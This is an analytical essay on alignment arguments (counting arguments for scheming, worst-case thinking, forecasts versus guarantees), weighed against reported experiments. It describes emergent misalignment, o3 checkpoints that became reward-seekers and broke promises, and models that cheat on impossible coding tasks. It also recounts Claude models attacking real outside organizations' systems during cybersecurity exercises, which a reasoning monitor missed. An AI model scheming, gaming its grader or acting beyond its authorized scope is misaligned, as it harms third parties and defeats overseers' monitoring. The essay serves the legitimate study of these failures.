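Some arguments go further and conclude that bad policies are likely because there are so many of them. Joe Carlsmith discussed one in a report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. According to this argument, a system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

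Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so if all functions that fit the 992 examples were equally likely, the network would have a 0.005 percent chance of being right on each new pair. Real networks do far better. Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data but less than 53 percent accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98 percent, although such solutions lay close by.

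This refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely, as Wolpert's averaging theorem does. It is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. The new addition problems came from the same distribution as the training examples, so a few more examples could have exposed a function that got them wrong. A schemer and an honest system would give the same answers on every such example. Belrose and Pope also cite more relevant evidence from Miller and colleagues that accuracy often carries over to different test sets, but the systems in those tests had no reason to behave differently once training ended.

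Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended arguments of this kind, replied that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted the programs or network settings that produce a function, because a simple function has many more of them. A 100-bit program can become a 1,000-bit program by adding 900 bits that do nothing, and there are 2^900 ways to choose those bits. A 110-bit program leaves room for only 890 such bits, so the 100-bit program has 1,024 times as many versions. Counting this way amounts to a simplicity prior, which favours the rule for addition over a table of arbitrary sums and so avoids the absurd prediction about overfitting.

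Hubinger's reply successfully defends the method, but it doesn't yet show that schemers are likely. That would require showing that more parameter settings of a real network produce schemers than produce honest systems, and that training is more likely to find them. Nobody has done this. Belrose and Pope think the inductive biases of networks work against schemers, partly because networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to small clues.

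*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. In a discussion below the essay, its author adds a biological parallel, that most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet natural selection repeatedly produces legs.

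According to the essay, counting still provides some evidence, but it provides less when the count doesn't reflect how developers actually train systems. That seems right. If nothing were known about training, the number of ways to go wrong would be a reason for caution. But researchers know a good deal about training, and that knowledge should be given more weight than the count.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a system needs exactly the right goal. A frog that snaps at any small black dot eats as well as one that aims at flies, if most black dots are flies. They conclude that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that a system's motives only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters. These arguments are a good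 reason not to demand perfect behaviour on every conceivable input. But someone still has to predict which inputs the system will encounter, and that is difficult when its own abilities and choices affect them.

### Assuming the worst

The theorems are about worst cases, and so is much thinking about AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has urged alignment researchers to think like computer security experts, who assume that an attacker will find any weakness. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people often confuse several distinct reasons for assuming that whatever could go wrong will.

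Computer security assumes the worst case because attackers search for it. If one in 10,000 combinations opens a lock, a passer-by who tries one will almost certainly fail, but a thief who tries them all will get in. Assuming the worst is a reasonable forecast there, and also for an AI system that searches widely for plans or tries to deceive its testers. It is a poor forecast for a hospital program, because no one is searching for the cases it gets wrong.

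Another reason to study worst cases is to find a solution that works as generally as possible. A method that is safe in the worst case is safe in all the others, and researchers can look for one without expecting the worst case to happen. A comment on the essay adds that worst cases are often much easier to reason about than realistic ones. To prove something about realistic conditions, a mathematician first has to describe them, which isn't necessary when the theorem allows any distribution. This explains why there are so many worst-case theorems, but it is not evidence that worst cases are common.

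People understandably object when such results are treated as forecasts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for expecting catastrophe rests on analogy instead of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute. Soares had conceded part of this in his earlier essay, where he wrote that people who doubt his view will likely keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared. He also named things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence and large gains in ability without a sharp left turn. The objection is a strong one against a confident prediction of disaster, but it doesn't apply to the claim that nobody has proved a system safe, because a proof would refute that claim.

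### Forecasting and certifying

A forecast is a prediction of what a system will probably do, while a certificate is a worst-case guarantee about its behavior. The table groups the arguments by whether they concern forecasts or certificates.

| Argument | What it concerns | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies pass the same tests | Certifying | Evidence other than behaviour that rules some of them out |
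| Clean trials limit failures only if tests resemble deployment | Certifying | A defensible limit on how much more common failures can be |
| Some failures are irreparable | How strict a certificate must be | Ways to contain or repair the damage |
| Wide searches find rare errors | Both | Limits on the search, or a scoring program without such errors |
| Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Forecasting | Large gains in ability with good behaviour intact |
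| Most possible policies are bad | Forecasting | Knowledge of which policies training favours |
| Training favours rules that generalize | Forecasting | Cases in which it favours rules that fail later |

In a footnote, Soares calls it silly to seek provable safety guarantees for advanced AI, and says he would call a system "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His pessimism is a forecast, so showing that guarantees are an unreasonable demand does not answer it. Belrose and Pope are also forecasting when they argue that training rarely produces schemers. Even if they are right, that does not guarantee that a particular system isn't a schemer.

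A prediction can be well supported even when the explanation for the predicted behaviour is not. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a program that accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job. Its accuracy does not show that those who leave early lack diligence, because working conditions and outside opportunities also affect how long people stay. Similarly, an AI system's long record of good behaviour can support a prediction about similar conditions without revealing which goal produced that behaviour. When several explanations are possible, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them.

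Tests can improve a forecast without guaranteeing how a system will behave. Suppose that, before testing, someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a system behaves well everywhere, a 37 percent chance that it misbehaves often enough to fail the tests, and a 3 percent chance that it behaves well only in tests. If the system passes, the chance that it behaves well everywhere rises to 60/63, or about 95 percent, and the chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to about 5 percent. More tests of the same kind will not change these figures, because the system would pass them under either remaining possibility.

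A 5 percent risk of this sort may be acceptable in a program that sorts email, since its users can switch it off, but it is far too high in one that controls a power grid. Reducing the risk would require evidence that favors one possibility over the other, for example about how often such training produces systems that behave well only in tests, or about what the network computes internally. Santos-Grueiro notes that linking internal features to robust alignment is still an open problem.

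## Comparing the arguments with how AI systems have behaved in new conditions

Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have published detailed accounts of how language models behave when conditions change. These accounts are evidence about the vacuity argument's further premise, that a learner is usually biased toward a rule that is still correct after a shift. They also show how well people predicted the models' behavior.

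### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to misbehave in matters unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and few of them had expected it.

The effect can be as large outside the training subject as within it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, then scored it from 0 to 1 on several tests. Its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two medical tests. They also fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, and 0.27 on a test of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models.

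The training examples fit both "give bad advice about medicine" and "be harmful", but these rules can lead to different behaviour on other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that narrow training of this kind selects a harmful persona, a character that then guides the model's behaviour on other subjects. This would fit the idea that pretraining changes which rules are simple. For a model trained on thousands of stories with villains, "be harmful" may be a short rule, while "be harmful, but only about medicine" needs an extra condition. The preference for simple rules that helps with the red pixel would then extend the harmful behaviour beyond medicine.

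In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning, looking for a model that fit the examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. They also recorded how fine-tuning changed the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, which suggests that the training altered something the two kinds of prompt share.

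A developer who assumed that bad medical examples would affect only medical answers would have been very wrong, and more medical tests would not have exposed the mistake. But the harm spread to other subjects in a pattern that makes sense in hindsight, not arbitrarily as it would in the random worlds that Wolpert averages over. Researchers soon used the pattern to make a prediction.

### Good conduct that carried over

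If bad conduct can spread from a narrow source, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They replaced 5 percent of a standard training mix with synthetic conversations that put good conduct under pressure. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real. The grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm, and openness to correction.

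The researchers compared the result with a model that had the same amount of standard training. They also varied the conversations and the rewards to find out what caused any improvement.

| Conversations in the 5 percent | What the grader rewarded | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve domains | Good traits | 53 independent tests | Better on 44, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| Health only | Good traits | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
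| All domains except health and science | Good traits | Health and mental health | Similar gains to training on all domains |
| Twelve domains | General helpfulness | 10 representative tests | No significant improvement |

The health-only model is the clearest test of a shift. One test sets impossible coding tasks, on which a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. Training on health conversations, which contained nothing about code, raised the score for avoiding cheating from 0.136 to 0.400. The control model, trained for general helpfulness on the same conversations, did not improve significantly, so the health-only model's improvement came from what the grader rewarded and not from the extra variety in the data.

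The model with the twelve-domain training also kept more of its good conduct when prompted or fine-tuned to behave badly. A prompt to play an incompetent medical adviser cut its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, while the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. When the researchers fine-tuned the twelve-domain model on bad medical advice, its scores on the three non-medical tests fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16, far less than in the earlier experiment. However, the model in the earlier experiment had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might give similar protection.

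This is good evidence for the view that training favours rules that generalize. The subject, the format and the grader all changed between training and testing, and most scores still improved. The researchers also stated the hypothesis in advance and designed controls that could have refuted it. But all 53 situations were tests, so the results cannot show whether the model would behave as well in situations that don't resemble tests. Three of the 53 scores also fell significantly, so a developer interested in one kind of conduct can't rely on the average.

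Scores on these traits rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so behaviour improved as abilities grew. This is the opposite of the sharp left turn Soares predicts, at least over this range of abilities. However, openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits, and it is close to the trait Soares worries about most, acceptance of being shut down.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent replication, reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. Samyani and Jozdien used their own synthetic conversations because OpenAI had not released its data. They suspect that these conversations were not good enough to teach the other models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If either is right, researchers cannot assume the same gain for a new model without measuring it.

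### The same rewards, a different lesson

A model can earn high scores because it does what its developers intend, or because it works out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of model a reward-seeker. The two kinds behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

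A reward-seeker and a model that follows intentions are harder to separate than the two goals in CoinRun, where a developer could move the coin during training. Suppose a developer adds new training cases to tell the two models apart. If the grader scores these cases correctly, both models get full marks. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker gets the higher score, and training pushes the model towards reward-seeking. Adding cases of this kind therefore cannot directly favour the model that follows intentions.

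Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example.

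In early trials, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what only one authority wanted at a time. Models tended to infer that other people wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its users. The researchers therefore used documents in which the grader and a second authority wanted conflicting things, so that the model could not satisfy both.

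The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had made a promise to a supervisor that it could keep only by leaving the task unfinished. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents stated that the grader rewards finishing | Documents stated that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
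|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The later version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. It already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before any of these documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which a model expects honesty to score well would therefore reveal little about what it does elsewhere.

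Choices with no moral content showed a similar trend. The researchers taught models that the grader and another authority disagreed about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more on average, while their choices between other authorities changed less. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

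Ajeya Cotra predicted this behaviour in 2022, as did Carlsmith in 2023. Both described models that come to care about whatever produces their reward. The experiment therefore supports the safety researchers' claim that training can resolve an ambiguity against the developer's intentions, and that it does so in at least one real system.

It is unclear how often this happens. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the model that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's project during a course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

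### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth case. Its fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes how the actual conditions differed from what the models had been told. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's computer. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had made it available. The prompt also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to touch.

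In a properly isolated exercise, "attack whatever you can reach" and "attack only what belongs to the exercise" lead to the same actions, because everything within reach belongs to the exercise. Because of the mistake, the two rules led to different actions. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

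Unlike the learner in the theorem, though, these models had evidence they could have used to work out whether they were in a simulation or a real system. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. Otherwise, it described the evidence as part of the simulation or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

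Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. If that belief explained their behavior, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. To test this, the researchers replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, as before. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet did stop the model from carrying out its original plan, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

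A reminder about which systems were in scope also had a short-lived effect. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased and that it pursued its task recklessly.

The other models behaved differently under similar conditions, so studying only one of the models would have been a poor way to predict what the others would do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but in most replays it continued.

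Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults, but its testing before release did not reveal that they could be this severe. The case supports people who want assumptions stated. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks because everyone assumed the exercise was isolated, and checking the network connection would have been far easier than predicting what the models would do if the isolation failed. But the case does not support the view that the kinds of failure that occur in new conditions are unpredictable, since the models were still pursuing their assigned task and showed no sign of seeking anything beyond it.

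### Which cases come to light

All these examples reached the public because somebody found them worth reporting. A company may have to explain a serious incident, but nobody writes up the millions of conversations in which a model handles something new without trouble. Reports of success are selective too, because a laboratory has more reason to publish a training method that worked than one that did nothing. Counting the published cases on each side is therefore a very poor way to estimate how often models behave well.

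Anthropic's account, unusually, gives the number of transcripts searched, which allows a rough estimate of how often such incidents occurred. The four incidents involved seven runs. In a later scan of about 481 million transcripts from a wide range of tests and training, the company found the same incidents and no others as severe, or about one run per 69 million transcripts. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to act this way. In an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, the company found six of the seven runs, or one per 23,500 transcripts. When the researchers built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

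Each of these figures describes a different distribution, so none of them is the failure rate. The first is reassuring only if deployment resembles the whole collection of transcripts. The last is more relevant to a customer whose work regularly puts a model in the situation of the simulated exercise, although Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 percent of the time.

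Searches can also miss important failures. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. When the company ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it did not flag the behaviour, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that could block actions while the model was working did catch the behaviour. A record built from written reasoning alone would undercount failures for which the model's reasoning gives a convincing excuse.

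Tests have a similar gap, because someone has to think of each situation before testing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. When staff were given limited use of it, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, built tests from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. This is a sensible way to learn about new conditions when the failures are minor enough to survive, but a model can pass the expanded set of tests and still fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

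### Attempts to predict generalization

It would be more useful to know before training, or at least before deployment, which of several possible rules a model will learn. Some researchers approach this by treating training as a form of selection. They borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads through a population. For a model, the population consists of its possible answers. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, and z records how strongly the answer shows some trait, then

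change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05 and the average of w is 1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 55 percent.

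Training can make a trait more common even when the trait isn't what earns the reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a toy model learned to choose actions that were rewarded for their quality, while a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward stayed the same. A shortcut such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it can spread in this way without anyone deliberately rewarding it.

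Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a more detailed framework of this kind, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training favours, such as those between Soares and his critics, with quantities that both sides can measure. Van der Weij and his colleagues checked it on several training set-ups.

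Equations like these describe how common a trait becomes on the training distribution. Flattery and honest praise might become more common together during training and differ only when the user is wrong. To predict what the model will do then, a researcher still has to know which of the two it learned.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, addresses new conditions more directly by proposing that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, while thinking about what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every task. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability required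 diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor.

If this holds for real models, varied training, the usual remedy for distribution shift, would remove shortcuts that work only in some settings but favour reward-seeking, the one shortcut that works wherever there is a grader. The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is consistent with this, but that experiment compared earlier and later versions of the model from one training run and did not vary task diversity.

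A few researchers have begun to compare forecasts with results. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards, though they describe some of the underlying correlations only as potential signals. Emergent misalignment varies from question to question, so developers could use a forecast of where it will be worst to decide what to test.

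*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tests a simpler forecast more precisely. The experiment edited a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, to give more credit for two formatting features. Training also penalized the language model, with strength β, for moving far from its starting point. In theory, if training runs until the language model stops changing, its response to the edit should be proportional to 1/β, so cutting β to a quarter should quadruple the response.

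In 18 training runs, including controls, the features became more common and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. But the level depended on the penalty β much less than it should have. The fitted trend implies that cutting the penalty to a quarter multiplied the response by only about 1.9. The researchers could explain this by assuming that training adds a hidden penalty to β. In a further test, they found the hidden penalty when they raised the reward for a feature, but not when they lowered the reward.

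The forecast was right about the direction and wrong about the size, even though the researchers made the change themselves, to features that a program can count. The experiment also did not require the model to act in unfamiliar conditions. A comparable forecast about honesty would have to specify, before deployment, how often a model will deceive people in situations its developers have not yet seen, and someone would then have to check whether the forecast was right.
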